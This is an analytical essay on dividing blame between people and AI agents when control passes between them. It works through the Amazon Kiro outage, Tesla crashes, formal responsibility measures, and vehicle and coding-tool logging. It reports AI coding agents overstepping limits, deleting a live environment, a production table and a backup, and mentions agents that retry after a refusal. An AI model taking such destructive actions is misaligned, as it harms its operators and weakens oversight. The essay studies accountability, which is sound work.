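Hart (2026) reports in *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* that Kiro normally needed approval from two people to push changes, but it had its operator's permissions, and a human error had made those broader than expected. An Amazon spokesperson, quoted in PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*, said that Kiro asks for authorisation before every action by default and that users configure what it may do.

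Both accounts could be largely true, since the access controls allowed Kiro to delete the environment and Kiro chose to do it. Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have done the same damage. But the comparison also depends on how likely an engineer would have been to delete a live environment to solve the problem, which Amazon doesn't address in its statement.

Amazon employed the engineer, made the tool and ran the service. Calling the outage user error protected the reputation of a product it sells to other companies. This resembles a moral crumple zone, although Amazon did not publicly name an engineer, and the available accounts don't show that anyone was punished. Amazon also introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems, which it would have had less reason to do if it believed one careless user was the whole problem.

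It remains unclear who set the permissions, whether the engineer using Kiro knew how broad they were, and whether anyone approved the deletion. Those facts would help more in deciding who deserves blame than a general argument about user error and AI error.

### When the nearest person deserves the blame

The person nearest an accident sometimes did cause it. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports a crash in which a Tesla hit a family's home in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. The NTSB found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which overrode Autopilot and gave the driver control of the car's speed. If the driver meant to do that, it would be misleading to say they absorbed the software's blame. If they mistook one pedal for the other, they may deserve less blame.

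Choosing a mode can also make a person responsible for what happens in it. Someone who turns off a safeguard to save time, knowing what it prevents, has little basis for complaint when that happens. McGee is a fairly clear example, because he repeatedly switched Autopilot back on after it had warned him about his inattention. Dana's choice of automatic mode at 14:10 was much more ordinary, but it still makes her partly responsible for mistakes she could have expected from an unsupervised agent. That choice doesn't make her responsible for what happened after 14:42, when automatic mode came back on without her knowledge.

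Safety investigators sometimes use a substitution test, in which they ask whether another competent person in the same position would probably have done the same thing. The test counts in favour of the operators at Three Mile Island, because another operator reading the same misleading gauge could easily have shut off the same pumps. It counts against the Uber driver in Tempe, since a driver who was watching the road would probably have braked.

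The test can be too lenient, because a mistake can be both common and careless. Many drivers look at their phones, and that doesn't excuse any of them. It also helps to ask whether the person could have avoided the mistake with reasonable effort. Putting a phone away takes almost no effort, but staying fully alert for hours while a machine does the work may be more than most people can manage. This is one reason to blame the Uber driver for using her phone but not for every lapse of attention that the job made likely.

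Finding the nearest person at fault also doesn't reduce anyone else's fault. A court dividing damages has to make the percentages add up to 100, so every point assigned to the driver is one fewer for the manufacturer. Moral blame doesn't have to add up to a fixed total, so Uber's poor supervision was just as bad whether or not its driver was watching a video.

In the invented example, Lee was the person nearest to the lost backup. Another competent engineer who took over the session at 14:50 would probably still have been reading it at 14:55, and asking Dana about the mode would not have helped. Lee did very little wrong, except perhaps not pausing the agent before finding out what it was doing.

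## How shares of responsibility can be calculated

The jury in Benavides v. Tesla assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee without using a formula. Computer scientists and engineers have proposed several formulas for calculating such shares. Most measure causal responsibility, which is how much someone's actions contributed to an outcome, whether or not that person was at fault.

### Counting the changes that make an act decisive

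Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* scores each act's responsibility for an outcome from 0 to 1. An act that did not cause the outcome scores 0. Any other act scores 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that act.

Suppose a candidate wins an election 11–0. No single voter could have changed the result. But if five of them had voted for the opponent, each of the remaining six votes would have been decisive, so k is 5 and each voter scores 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six winning votes is already decisive, so k is 0 and each of those six voters scores 1. The five people who voted for the loser score 0.

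In the database example, the agent issued the command that deleted the production table, and Dana approved it. If either act had been missing, the table would have survived, so each scores 1. The scores don't have to add up to a fixed total. If the company had also required a second engineer's approval and received it, all three acts would score 1. But if one engineer's approval had been enough and both had approved, each approval would score 1/2.

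The scores also depend on how an investigator models the event. Chockler and Halpern imagine two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle and never miss. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. Her throw scores 1 if the investigator allows for the possibility that Billy throws and misses, and 1/2 if the investigator rules that out as unrealistic. Dana would be in Suzy's position if a scheduled script had been about to delete the same table a minute later.

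Chockler and Halpern define blame separately from responsibility, because a person can cause a harm without having had any reason to expect it. A person's degree of blame is their average responsibility across the situations they thought possible before acting, weighted by how likely each seemed. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, and only one rifle holds a live bullet. The marksman with the bullet has a responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. If none of them knows who has the bullet and each rifle seems equally likely to hold it, each marksman has a degree of blame of 1/10.

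Suppose Dana thought there was a 2% chance that the table was the production table. Her approval would destroy production data only in that case, so her blame is 0.02, although her responsibility is 1. But suppose the prompt also displayed the database's name, and anyone who read it would have been 95% sure that this was production. Her blame is 0.95 if it is based on what she should have known. Chockler and Halpern allow for both calculations, but their formula can't determine which is fair. In their example, a doctor prescribes a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure, and a lawyer argues that the doctor should have known.

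People can apply the same method to what they know after the event. If spraying a cornfield raises a neighbour's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%, and the neighbour catches one, there is a one-in-three chance that the spraying caused it. The farmer's blame is 1/3, which suggests damages of $100 for a cold costing $300. A company could reason similarly if automatic mode had raised its monthly risk of an outage from 20% to 30% and nobody could find out what caused a particular outage.

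The biggest weakness of the responsibility score is that every decisive act scores 1. A voter who decides an election 1–0 scores 1, and so does each of the hundred people whose votes win one 100–99. In the case of the overwritten backup, the agent's command, Dana's earlier approval, Lee's failure to pause the agent and somebody's decision to leave the backup within reach would each score 1 if changing that act alone would have saved the data.

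One way to narrow the list is to consider what is normal. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a refined definition of causation that does this, because people's judgments about causes are known to depend on what is normal. Leaving the only recent backup where an agent can overwrite it is unusual, at least in a well-run company, whereas spending five minutes reading an unfamiliar session is not. That would point away from Lee, but someone still has to decide what counts as normal.

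### Measuring how much the person adds

Chockler and Halpern's score applies to one event whose facts are known. The engineers Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer wanted a measure that designers could use before anything went wrong, averaged over many uncertain events. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, define the human share as:

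Human share = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Z is the final action and Y is the automation's output. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A yes-or-no decision has an entropy of 1 bit if both outcomes are equally likely and 0 if the outcome is certain. H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty about the final action that remains after learning the automation's output. The human share is 0 if the output completely determines the final action and 1 if it provides no information about it.

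Suppose a tool recommends approving half of all changes and rejecting the other half, and a reviewer departs from its recommendation 3% of the time, equally often in each direction. The final decisions are still evenly split, so H(Z) is 1 bit. The remaining uncertainty is:

H(Z | Y) = −0.03 log₂ 0.03 − 0.97 log₂ 0.97 ≈ 0.19 bits

The reviewer's share is therefore about 0.19. It is much larger than 3% because entropy gives extra weight to rare, surprising events.

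The formula doesn't include whether the departures were any good. Suppose the tool is wrong 3% of the time, again equally often in each direction, and compare five reviewers:

| Reviewer | Departures | Human share | Wrong final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows every recommendation | 0% | 0 | 3% |
| Departs exactly when the tool is wrong | 3% | 0.19 | 0% |
| Departs at random | 3% | 0.19 | 5.8% |
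| Tosses a coin every time | 50% | 1 | 50% |
| Always does the opposite | 100% | 0 | 97% |

An expert who catches every mistake gets the same share as someone who departs from the recommendations just as often but at random, and a person who tosses a coin gets more than either. A reviewer who always does the opposite of the recommendation gets a share of zero, because anyone who knew the recommendation could predict the decision. A high share therefore shows that a person influenced the decisions, but doesn't show that they improved them.

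The result can also change greatly depending on how the automation's output, Y, is defined. Suppose a user approves 90% of a coding agent's permission prompts, regardless of the command. If Y is the fact that the agent asked for permission, it never varies, so all the variation in the answers comes from the user and the human share is 100%. Suppose instead that Y is the particular command, that the agent chooses evenly among 1,000 commands, and that Z is the command that runs, if any. Most of the uncertainty is then about which command the agent will choose, and the human share falls to about 5%. The user and the answers are the same in both calculations. The second seems closer to what people mean by control over the work, but an employer who wanted to blame the user could present the first.

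#### What the model predicts and what people do

Douer and Meyer applied the model to a weapon that identifies targets and leaves the final decision to an operator. If the operator is rational and shares the designers' priorities, the human share of responsibility falls below 20% once the automation is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects. The result is the same whether the operator must authorise each attack or can only stop it, because the model leaves out time. This omission matters for handovers because a veto is of little use to an operator who has only two seconds to use it.

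In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) tested the model on 60 students. The students played quality inspectors who used the length of a rectangle to judge whether an item was defective. A light showed an automated system's classification of the item. For half the students, the lengths of good and defective items overlapped more, which made the task harder. Every student worked with both a weak and a strong system.

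| Student's ability | System's ability | Predicted human share | Measured human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 69% | 77% |
| Low | High | 12% | 46% |
| High | Low | 87% | 85% |
| High | High | 47% | 60% |

The predictions were fairly close except when a weak student had a strong system. These students relied far too much on their own judgement and would have done better by copying the light. Their bad departures from it raised their measured share of responsibility to 46%, compared with the predicted 12%, so the problem with random departures also occurs with real people who are trying to do well.

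A second experiment gave 30 weak students two strong systems. One weighted the two possible errors as the students were supposed to, and the students' measured share of responsibility was 43%, again far above the predicted 12%. The other flagged items as defective much more readily, and only about half of the items it flagged were defective. The students rightly relied on it less, and their share rose to 85%, above the predicted 73%. A very capable system can therefore leave much of the responsibility with the person if its designers and its user have different priorities.

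The students' sense of their own contribution correlated closely with the measured shares (0.94) across the six combinations of student and system in the two experiments. But these were six group averages, which can agree well even when individuals misjudge themselves. The questions were also about how much the students had used the system and whether they could have managed without it, not whether they should answer for a mistake. In both experiments, the students' opinion of the system influenced their sense of contribution more than their measured contribution did.

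The 2018 measure is an average, so it can't determine who was responsible for one deleted table. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) presents three retrospective measures, two of which apply to a single interaction.

### Dividing blame among several parties

The Shapley value, a method from game theory, divides a loss into shares that add up to the whole, which neither of the previous approaches does. An investigator imagines correcting the parties' behaviour one at a time, in every possible order, and works out how much each correction reduces the loss. A party's share is the average reduction from correcting its behaviour, taken over all the orders.

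In the 100–99 election, changing any one of the hundred winning votes would have prevented the victory, so each of those voters gets 1/100. Chockler and Halpern mention that Halpern was working on a Shapley-based definition for cases like this. For the deleted table, the agent's command and Dana's approval would each get 1/2. If a second engineer also had to approve, each of the three would get 1/3. That could tempt a company to add approvers just to dilute everyone's blame, though adding them would not lower anyone's score under Chockler and Halpern's definition.

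Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, extend the method to parties that make a series of decisions, each affecting the next. They measure the loss as the gap between the results the parties can expect and the best they could achieve together. Party i's blame is:

βᵢ = Σ w(S) × [Δ(S with i) − Δ(S)]

Here Δ(S) is how much the result would improve if the parties in group S did their best while everyone else carried on as before. The sum covers every group S that leaves out party i. With n parties in total and s of them in S, the weight w(S) is s!(n − s − 1)!/n!, which makes the sum an average over all the orders.

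Suppose mistakes and delays in Dana's work with the agent cost $100,000 a year. The first column of figures shows what would remain if one or both of them did as well as possible. In the second, Dana has become stricter and refuses many more commands:

| | Dana as she is now | Stricter Dana |
|---|---|---|
| Loss with nobody corrected | $100,000 | $90,000 |
| Loss with only Dana corrected | $50,000 | $50,000 |
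| Loss with only the agent corrected | $20,000 | $60,000 |
| Loss with both corrected | $0 | $0 |
| Agent's Shapley share | $65,000 | $40,000 |
| Dana's Shapley share | $35,000 | $50,000 |

In the first case, correcting Dana saves $50,000 if she is corrected before the agent and $20,000 if she is corrected after it, so her share is the average, $35,000. If she becomes stricter, she stops more of the agent's mistakes and the loss falls by $10,000. Correcting her first then saves only $40,000, but correcting her second saves $60,000, because all her refusals would be pointless with a faultless agent and would cost that much in delays. Her share therefore rises to $50,000, even though her strictness reduced the loss.

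Triantafyllou and colleagues found the same flaw in a simulation where a worker agent moved around a grid and a supervisor agent could override it but incurred a penalty for doing so. The Shapley value did not give the supervisor its lowest blame when the supervisor had a correct model of the worker and responded to it as well as possible.

Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no method can at once distribute exactly the whole loss, treat equal contributors equally, assign nothing to parties that contribute nothing, and never increase a party's blame when its performance improves. They propose average participation, which leaves some of the loss unassigned. In the example, it would assign Dana about $33,000 of the loss at first and $28,000 after she became stricter. A company that wants its engineers to supervise well may care more about that incentive than about accounting for every dollar.

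These calculations require each party's policy, meaning how it would act in every situation, not just the one that occurred. An investigator usually has to estimate this from past behaviour. In the simulations, using the best estimate typically gave a party too much blame, and the excess grew as the estimates got worse. Triantafyllou and colleagues also describe a cautious version that never assigns a party more blame because of this uncertainty, though it leaves more of the loss unassigned.

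#### Agents that would have tried again

A party's policy also matters when the investigator is interested in a single event. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) describes an assassin who has two chances to poison someone's water and does so at the first. Under Chockler and Halpern's definition, the assassin's responsibility is 1 if they would have let the second chance pass, but only 1/2 if they would have used it. Likewise, a coding agent that would have tried another command after a refusal could score lower than one that would have given up. The paper proposes a family of measures that give the assassin a score of 1 in both cases.

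In another of its examples, a bodyguard puts an antidote in the water, and an assassin sees this and poisons the wine instead. A standard definition of causation makes the bodyguard's choice a cause of the death, because an antidote in the wine would have neutralised the poison. But the assassin would then have poisoned the water, so the bodyguard had no control over the outcome. The paper's new definition excludes the bodyguard. An engineer who blocks one route to a database would be in a similar position if the agent always looked for another route.

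In simulations of a card game, such corrections to the definition changed the players' responsibility scores by up to 50–112% in total, depending on the measure. Responsibility is also harder to calculate when behaviour is partly random, as a language model's usually is, because several models of it can fit the observations equally well and still imply different answers about what would have happened if one action had been different.

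### Finding the failed step automatically

Calculating shares requires first finding the acts that mattered, which can take a long time if several agents have produced hundreds of steps. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested whether language models could find such acts. They collected failure logs from 127 systems, each made up of several language-model agents, and labelled each failure with the agent responsible and the step of the decisive error.

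The best of the three methods identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases, but the right step in only 14.2%. An investigator who trusted its results would have blamed the wrong agent almost half the time. Some methods did worse than random guessing. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were not accurate enough for practical use either. These results date from 2025, and current models may do much better.

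Even a perfect method of this kind could find the command that deleted the table without establishing whether a reasonable person would have approved it. Looking for a single "decisive" step also works better for a software bug than for an accident like the lost backup, which any of several people could have prevented.

### The data each calculation needs

The calculations require very different evidence, and a complete list of what happened is enough for none of the first four:

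| Calculation | What an investigator needs |
|---|---|
| Chockler and Halpern's responsibility | Each act, and the rules that determined what would have happened without it |
| Chockler and Halpern's blame | The same, plus what each person knew or could have seen |
| Douer and Meyer's average share | Many pairs of recommendations and final actions from a period when nothing important changed |
| Shapley value | Each party's likely behaviour and its results in situations that did not occur |
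| Automated search for the failed step | A full record of the agents' messages and actions |

Responsibility for the deleted table is fairly easy to calculate, because under the tool's rules a refusal would have stopped the command. Blame is harder to calculate, because a log may include Dana's approval but not the text on her screen at the time.

Douer and Meyer's average needs a lot of data when departures are rare. If a reviewer departs from two recommendations in 100, spread evenly, the share is about 0.14, and with four departures it is about 0.24. Chance alone could easily produce that difference. More decisions help only if the tool, the reviewer and the work stay much the same, but a coding agent may receive several updates before a team has collected enough.

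### Causal contribution and fault

A person can contribute a great deal to a harm without doing anything wrong. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out a person's intentions and alternatives, though they consider both necessary for moral judgement. Lee's failure to pause the agent might score 1 even if Lee had no reason to pause it.

A person with a small causal share may still be at fault. Douer and Meyer distinguish causal responsibility from role responsibility, which covers the duties a person has been given. Under their measure, a reviewer who approves everything has a causal share of 0. That is excusable if the reviewer had no way to judge the changes, but the employer should complain about it if the reviewer could have judged them and didn't bother to read them. The share is the same in both cases, so someone has to find out whether the reviewer could have judged the changes.

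Courts also divide responsibility in ways that these formulas don't reproduce. Suppose Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit a $100 bottle at the same moment, and either would have broken it. Each throw scores 1/2. Chockler and Halpern point out that under the American doctrine of joint and several liability, the owner can recover the full $100 from Suzy if Billy has no money, rather than the $50 her score might suggest. The rule protects the owner when one wrongdoer can't pay, a concern unrelated to how much Suzy contributed.

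The law may also treat a later deliberate act as replacing an earlier cause. The legal scholars H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré discuss a person who drops a lit cigarette near a forest and another who pours oil on the resulting fire as it is dying out. In their view, only the second person caused the forest fire. Chockler and Halpern's framework can count the first person as a cause too, if the second person would not have started a fire alone. The difference could matter when a new supervisor takes over a problem and knowingly makes it worse.

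These measures are probably most useful for checking claims about control. Douer and Meyer suggest using theirs to expose cases where people face blame for outcomes they barely influenced. If a company describes its reviewers as the main safeguard against bad changes, but their decisions almost never differ from the tool's recommendations, the company should have to explain what the reviewers add. It could show that they catch the few mistakes that matter, which would require checking the quality of their decisions as well as calculating their share of responsibility.

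## How changes of control are logged

Most of these calculations depend on knowing who had control and when it changed. Vehicle regulators have specified in some detail what a recorder must store about this. Coding tools store far more data than a car's recorder, but the data may not show whether anyone checked the agent's work.

### What vehicle recorders store

Under United Nations Regulation 157, every car with an automated lane-keeping system must have a device that records how the driver and the system interacted. An ordinary crash recorder is not enough because it typically saves data only if a crash is severe enough to deploy the airbags. It may miss a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist, as Chen and Hynd (2025) point out in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, a report for the British government.

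The recorder must log each time the system switches on or off, issues a transition demand, reduces or ignores the driver's input, starts or ends an emergency manoeuvre, or begins a stopping manoeuvre. It must also log collisions, severe failures and some lane changes. The entry for a switch-off must show whether the driver used the off switch, turned the wheel, or pressed a pedal while holding the wheel. The entry for a transition demand must include the reason, such as a motorway exit, a system failure or an unfastened seat belt.

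Each entry includes the date and the time to the second, and investigators must be able to tell which software version was running. The clock may be wrong by up to a second, but if two entries have the same time, the data must show which came first. The entries must survive a crash and remain readable without the car's main power supply. Once the memory is full, new entries replace the oldest. According to a footnote, regulators were considering a capacity of 2,500 timestamps, or about six months of use.

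These entries show whether a driver pressed the off switch or turned the wheel, but not whether the turn was deliberate or a flinch. When the driver uses the steering wheel, the car must check whether they are attentive, but the regulation doesn't require the recorder to store the result. That seems a missed opportunity, because the car already has this information and it would help show whether the driver was ready to take over.

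Section 63a of the German Road Traffic Act requires highly and fully automated cars to store their position and the time, both from satellite navigation, whenever control passes between the driver and the system. They must do the same when the system prompts the driver to take over and when it has a technical fault. The section does not require the reason for a change of control, which the UN regulation requires instead of the position.

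The German data must normally be deleted after six months, or after three years if the car was in an accident. Someone who needs the data to make or defend a claim over the accident can require the car's keeper to arrange their release. For driverless vehicles, section 1g of the same law also covers the times when a remote supervisor approves an alternative manoeuvre. This is the closest of these vehicle rules to logging a person's answer to a permission prompt.

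### What the new UN rules add

Rules that a UN forum adopted in June 2026 extend data recording to many more kinds of automated vehicle. UN News reports that vehicles must record safety-relevant data and make it available for oversight, and manufacturers must monitor how their vehicles perform on the road. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of an April 2026 guidance document, the recorder must log when a feature switches on or off, when the vehicle leaves the conditions the feature was designed for, and how the vehicle falls back to a safe state. A collision or similar event triggers more detailed recording of the vehicle's movements and sensor information.

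That recording must include images from 7 seconds before the trigger to 7 seconds after it, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The images could show investigators what was happening around the time of a crash, but 7 seconds is too short to cover many handovers. In May 2026, Britain's Department for Transport gave the UN group on recorders an example from a US crash investigation, which GlobalAutoRegs also summarises. The first alert lasted five seconds and the second eight, and the third was an instruction to the driver to put their hands on the wheel. If a car crashed just as the third alert began, 7 seconds of images would miss the entire first alert. Investigators would still need timestamped entries to work out how the handover unfolded.

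GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a further requirement that the vehicle's own display show when a feature switched on and off, subject to data-protection limits on the timestamps. Drivers could then check part of the record without relying on the manufacturer, which would be useful in a dispute like the one over the crash data in *Benavides v. Tesla*.

The United Nations (2026) notified countries of the new draft regulation on 30 July, and it will take effect after six months unless more than a fifth of them object.

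### What the data are for

In September 2022, the UN working party on automated vehicles agreed that the primary purpose of these recorders was to monitor safety and identify when the automated system was in control. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), it accepted that people could also use the data to decide liability, but said that this was not the main goal.

Chen and Hynd say that a record showing the automated system was in control would establish that the manufacturer, or in Great Britain the authorised company, was legally liable instead of the user-in-charge. Control alone doesn't establish this, although that will often be the right result. Under the British Act, a user can lose their immunity once a transition period ends, even if the vehicle is still driving itself. An investigator would therefore need to know when the transition demand began and when the period ended,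 as well as whether the user or the system was driving.

### Control at the moment of impact

Suppose a car issues a transition demand at 18:02:10, the driver turns the wheel at 18:02:13, and the car hits a van at 18:02:14. The driver had control at impact, but the system had been driving until a second earlier. An investigator who looked only at the last log entry before the crash would see that the driver turned the wheel, but not that the car had issued a transition demand three seconds before that.

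In 2022, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) reported on 16 crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot had hit emergency or road-maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot gave up control less than one second before the first impact. A count based on who or what had control at impact could have classed many of these as ordinary crashes by human drivers.

The drivers still had a duty to watch the road. Where there was video, NHTSA found that the scene ahead would have been visible for an average of eight seconds before impact. This is a good reason to hold the drivers partly responsible, but it doesn't justify leaving Autopilot out of the crash statistics.

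NHTSA's crash-reporting order, first issued in 2021, addresses the problem with a longer window, counting automation as in use if it was on at any time within 30 seconds of the crash. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) asked for public comments on extending the reporting requirements. After receiving 14 comments, the agency sought approval to extend them for another three years in a simpler form that focuses on safety-critical information.

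The 30-second rule determines which crashes companies must report, not who was at fault. It will include some crashes that had little to do with automation, such as one where a driver deliberately took control and then ran a red light 25 seconds later. A shorter window would exclude more of these, but it would also miss more crashes where the driver was still readjusting to driving. Even 30 seconds may be too short for some purposes, since the drivers Merat and colleagues studied took longer than that to steer steadily again.

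United Nations Regulation 157 also uses 30 seconds. Investigators must be able to retrieve the recorder's entries for the 30 seconds before the crash recorder was triggered. If there are none, they must at least be able to retrieve the entry for the last time the system switched on or off since the car started.

That addition would suit coding agents better than a fixed window. In the invented example, the agent overwrote the backup at 14:55, 13 minutes after the mode changed and five minutes after Lee took over. A 30-second window would include neither change. Looking back to the last change of mode and the last change of supervisor would find both, however long ago they happened.

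### What coding tools record

Farrag and Saber examined what an investigator could later learn from the records that coding agents leave. They compared the software controls, which determine what an agent can do, with the vendors' terms, which assign responsibility for the result. These two sets of rules are usually not coordinated.

In August 2026 they archived 121 documents, of which 107 were distinct. The collection covered four tools (GitHub Copilot's cloud agent, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code), the controls on GitHub that apply to their work, and 18 policy documents from seven providers. Farrag and Saber divided the work into nine events: task assignment, plan approval, writing the change, opening a pull request, running automated checks, review, approval, merge and deployment. They then looked for up to five kinds of information about each event. These are their findings for the approval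 of a pull request from Copilot:

| Dimension | Question | Copilot at approval |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Who may do this? | Neither the agent nor the user who assigned the task |
| Execution | Who did it, and under whose identity? | A different person |
| Verification | Who must check, and does anything force them to? | Copilot can't approve its own work, and teams can add approval rules |
| Consequence | Whom do the vendor's terms make responsible? | The user |
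| Record | What shows that it happened? | A log entry for the submitted review |

The terms often require the user to check the agent's output, but for all 36 combinations of tool and event, Farrag and Saber found no record in the documentation that would show the user had done so.

The terms don't help fill the gap, because they treat the agent's output as a whole. None of the 18 policy documents uses any of the nine event names in its software sense. Where "assignment" appears, for example, it refers to transferring the agreement or the licence.

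A claim that something is missing is easy to get wrong, and Farrag and Saber are unusually open about this. They had made eight narrower claims of this kind, and later readers disproved five by finding pages that the first reading had missed or misjudged. The main finding held up in two further readings of the tools' documentation, but there could still be an exception. The finding also covers only what vendors document, so a tool could store something useful that its documentation leaves out.

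Farrag and Saber cite a study by Peralta and colleagues, who inspected by hand 717 pull requests from coding agents in real projects. Of those that people merged, 15.4% showed explicit involvement by a reviewer and 5.5% showed no visible interaction. Of those that people rejected, 33.1% had no visible reason for the rejection. Someone may have read a change carefully without leaving a trace, so these figures measure the quality of the records better than the quality of the reviews.

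### Checks that compel and checks that advise

A log entry is also hard to interpret without knowing whether the person had to act. Farrag and Saber distinguish checks that compel from checks that only advise, and Jarmak similarly separates effective gates from advisory reviews. GitHub advises users to review an agent's pull request thoroughly before merging, but this advice doesn't prevent them from merging it unread. By default, however, a user with the right permissions must approve GitHub's automated workflows before they run on Copilot's pull requests.

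Even that second check requires only a click. GitHub's default is for someone to review the code first, but a user who clicks without reading it gets the same result and leaves the same record.

Farrag and Saber classified 18 checks, 15 of which compel compliance, but users can turn on, turn off or get around 13 of those. For nine of the 15, the vendor doesn't state whether the check is on by default, so Farrag and Saber had to infer it. An investigator who finds an approval therefore also needs to know the settings at the time. A missing second person's approval suggests that someone bypassed a control if the rules required that approval, but otherwise it may only mean that the team never turned the rule on.

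The contracts vary too. GitHub's terms for individual users make them responsible for reviewing, testing and validating output. Farrag and Saber searched three documents that apply to customers with volume licences and found no such duty. An engineer at a large company might therefore not find the duty in the contract, though other law could still impose it.

### Who wrote the change and who approved it

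The tools credit authors differently. When Copilot makes a commit (a saved set of changes), GitHub names the agent as the author and the person who assigned the work as co-author. By default, Claude Code keeps the user as the author and adds the model as a co-author in a line at the end of the commit message. Users can turn this line off. Claude Code also posts replies to code reviews under the user's account and labels them in the text as written by the agent.

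An investigator who searched only for commits with an agent as author would probably find Copilot's work and miss Claude Code's. Copilot's arrangement emphasises who produced the change, while Claude Code's emphasises who is likely to answer for it, and neither is clearly wrong. But the author field therefore has no consistent meaning, and Farrag and Saber found no standard in GitHub's or the Git project's documentation for naming agents.

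Approvals have a similar problem. GitHub's audit log, which organisations use to trace activity in their accounts, records each submitted review. But the documented fields don't include the verdict, so an approval looks the same as a review that only makes comments. The log keeps these entries for 180 days. Farrag and Saber conclude that nobody could tell from the published record who endorsed a change seven months earlier.

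A pull request's own page normally shows who approved it, but not what the reviewer checked. A company that relied on the audit log alone couldn't tell who approved the pull request.

It is also becoming less certain who approved a change. Cursor sells a product that can approve low-risk pull requests by itself. The user sets the highest level of risk it may approve, and the product assesses each change. It withholds approval if an automated reviewer has found problems that need a person's attention. Cursor says the product doesn't replace a full code review, and its terms make the user responsible for evaluating the agent's suggestions and for all the risks of using them.

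Farrag and Saber acknowledge that these positions are compatible in contract law, because someone can delegate a task and still be responsible for it. They object that the result is an ordinary approval whether a person or the product made the judgement. GitHub has a field that marks actions by AI agents, but some of Cursor's automations run with the credentials of the user who set them up, and others use a shared team account. Farrag and Saber found no page saying that GitHub would mark the shared account as an agent.

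On 1 September 2026, GitHub announced a similar option, off by default, that lets administrators authorise Copilot's code review to approve changes. As such products spread, an approval will become weaker evidence that a person has looked at the code.

### Marking code that AI wrote

Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, record an AI tool's contribution separately from the person's responsibility. Under their rules for coding assistants, contributors should name the AI model in an "Assisted-by" line. Only a person may add the "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies that the contributor has the right to submit the code. That person must review the AI-generated code and take full responsibility for the contribution.

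This is clearer than listing a person and an agent as co-authors, because each line has one meaning. The sign-off resembles the pilots' exchange because a named person accepts responsibility at a particular moment. It doesn't prove that the person read the code, and the rule depends on contributors being honest about the tools they used.

Other developers have proposed formats that record more detail. Agent Trace, an open format that Cursor published in January 2026, links ranges of lines of code to the conversation that produced them. It can label each range as the work of a person, an AI, both or an unknown contributor, and name the model. Git AI, an open-source tool, stores similar information in notes attached to commits. These formats could help a developer who finds a strange line learn what the agent was asked to do.

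These formats would have been little help with Dana's database, however. The agent deleted a table and overwrote a backup by running commands, which didn't require changing any code. The formats also track who wrote something, but the main uncertainty at 14:42 and 14:50 was who was supervising the agent and in which mode.

### A handover record

None of these logs would give a full account of what happened to Dana and Lee. The handover record proposed here combines parts of these logs into an entry that records who passed control of what to whom, when, why and on what terms. It is not an existing standard.

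The fields for the time, the trigger and the change of mode come from the vehicle recorders. The giver and receiver fields correspond to the identities that Farrag and Saber look for at each event, and the acknowledgement field comes from the pilots' exchange. Another field records what the receiver was shown, which almost all of these logs omit. The scope field states what the receiver may do or must look after.

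The expiry states when the transfer lapses unless someone renews it. GitHub's automatic merging shows why this is needed. A user can set a pull request to merge once it has the required approvals and has passed its checks, by which time the person who approved it may have moved on. Automatic merging stays on even if a person or agent with permission to change the code adds to it in the meantime. Teams can address this with optional settings, but an expiry would make the time limit explicit.

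Here is the record for two moments in the invented example:

| Field | Dana's approval | Lee's takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14:42 | 14:50 |
| Giver | Dana | Dana |
| Receiver | The agent | Lee |
| Scope | Deletion of one table, and every later action that automatic mode allows | The running session and the duty to watch it |
| Mode before | Permission prompts | Automatic |
| Mode after | Automatic | Automatic |
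| Trigger | Dana's approval, which restores automatic mode under the tool's rules | Lee takes over the session |
| What the receiver was shown | The agent received the approval. Dana saw the command, but nothing about the mode. | The session, but no notice of the mode |
| Acknowledgement | Dana approved the deletion. Nobody confirmed the mode change. | Lee took the session without confirming the mode |
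| Expiry | None | None |

The 14:42 entry includes both what Dana saw and what the agent received, because she handed over control without knowing it. Ideally, the tool would write two entries, one for the deletion and one for the mode, to make it clear that she had agreed to only one of them.

A full record would also include the prompt exactly as it appeared on her screen. This would show whether the prompt named the production database, which could equally count for or against her.

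The mode doesn't change at 14:50, but the record should still include it because Lee is new to the session. If the tool had filled in the mode automatically, Lee would have had the correct mode without relying on Dana, who had it wrong.

Farrag and Saber mention a serious objection to records of this kind. Reading code leaves no natural trace, so forcing people to record that they have read it may produce evidence of compliance instead of judgement, since people can press an acknowledgement button without thinking. This is less of a problem for the handover record because most of its fields describe what the software did and displayed, and the tool can fill those in without asking anyone. But the record can't show that Lee understood what automatic mode allowed, even if Lee had confirmed it.

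The record could also make unfair blame more likely if a company kept only part of it. Dana's four-second approval of the deletion is easy to measure and sounds damning. If the log stored her response time but not the contents of the prompt, investigators would have the evidence against her without the evidence about the tool. Companies can also study handovers without tracking individuals. Regulation 157 offers a model, since national law can require investigators' data to leave out dates and identities and give only the time between each event and the crash.

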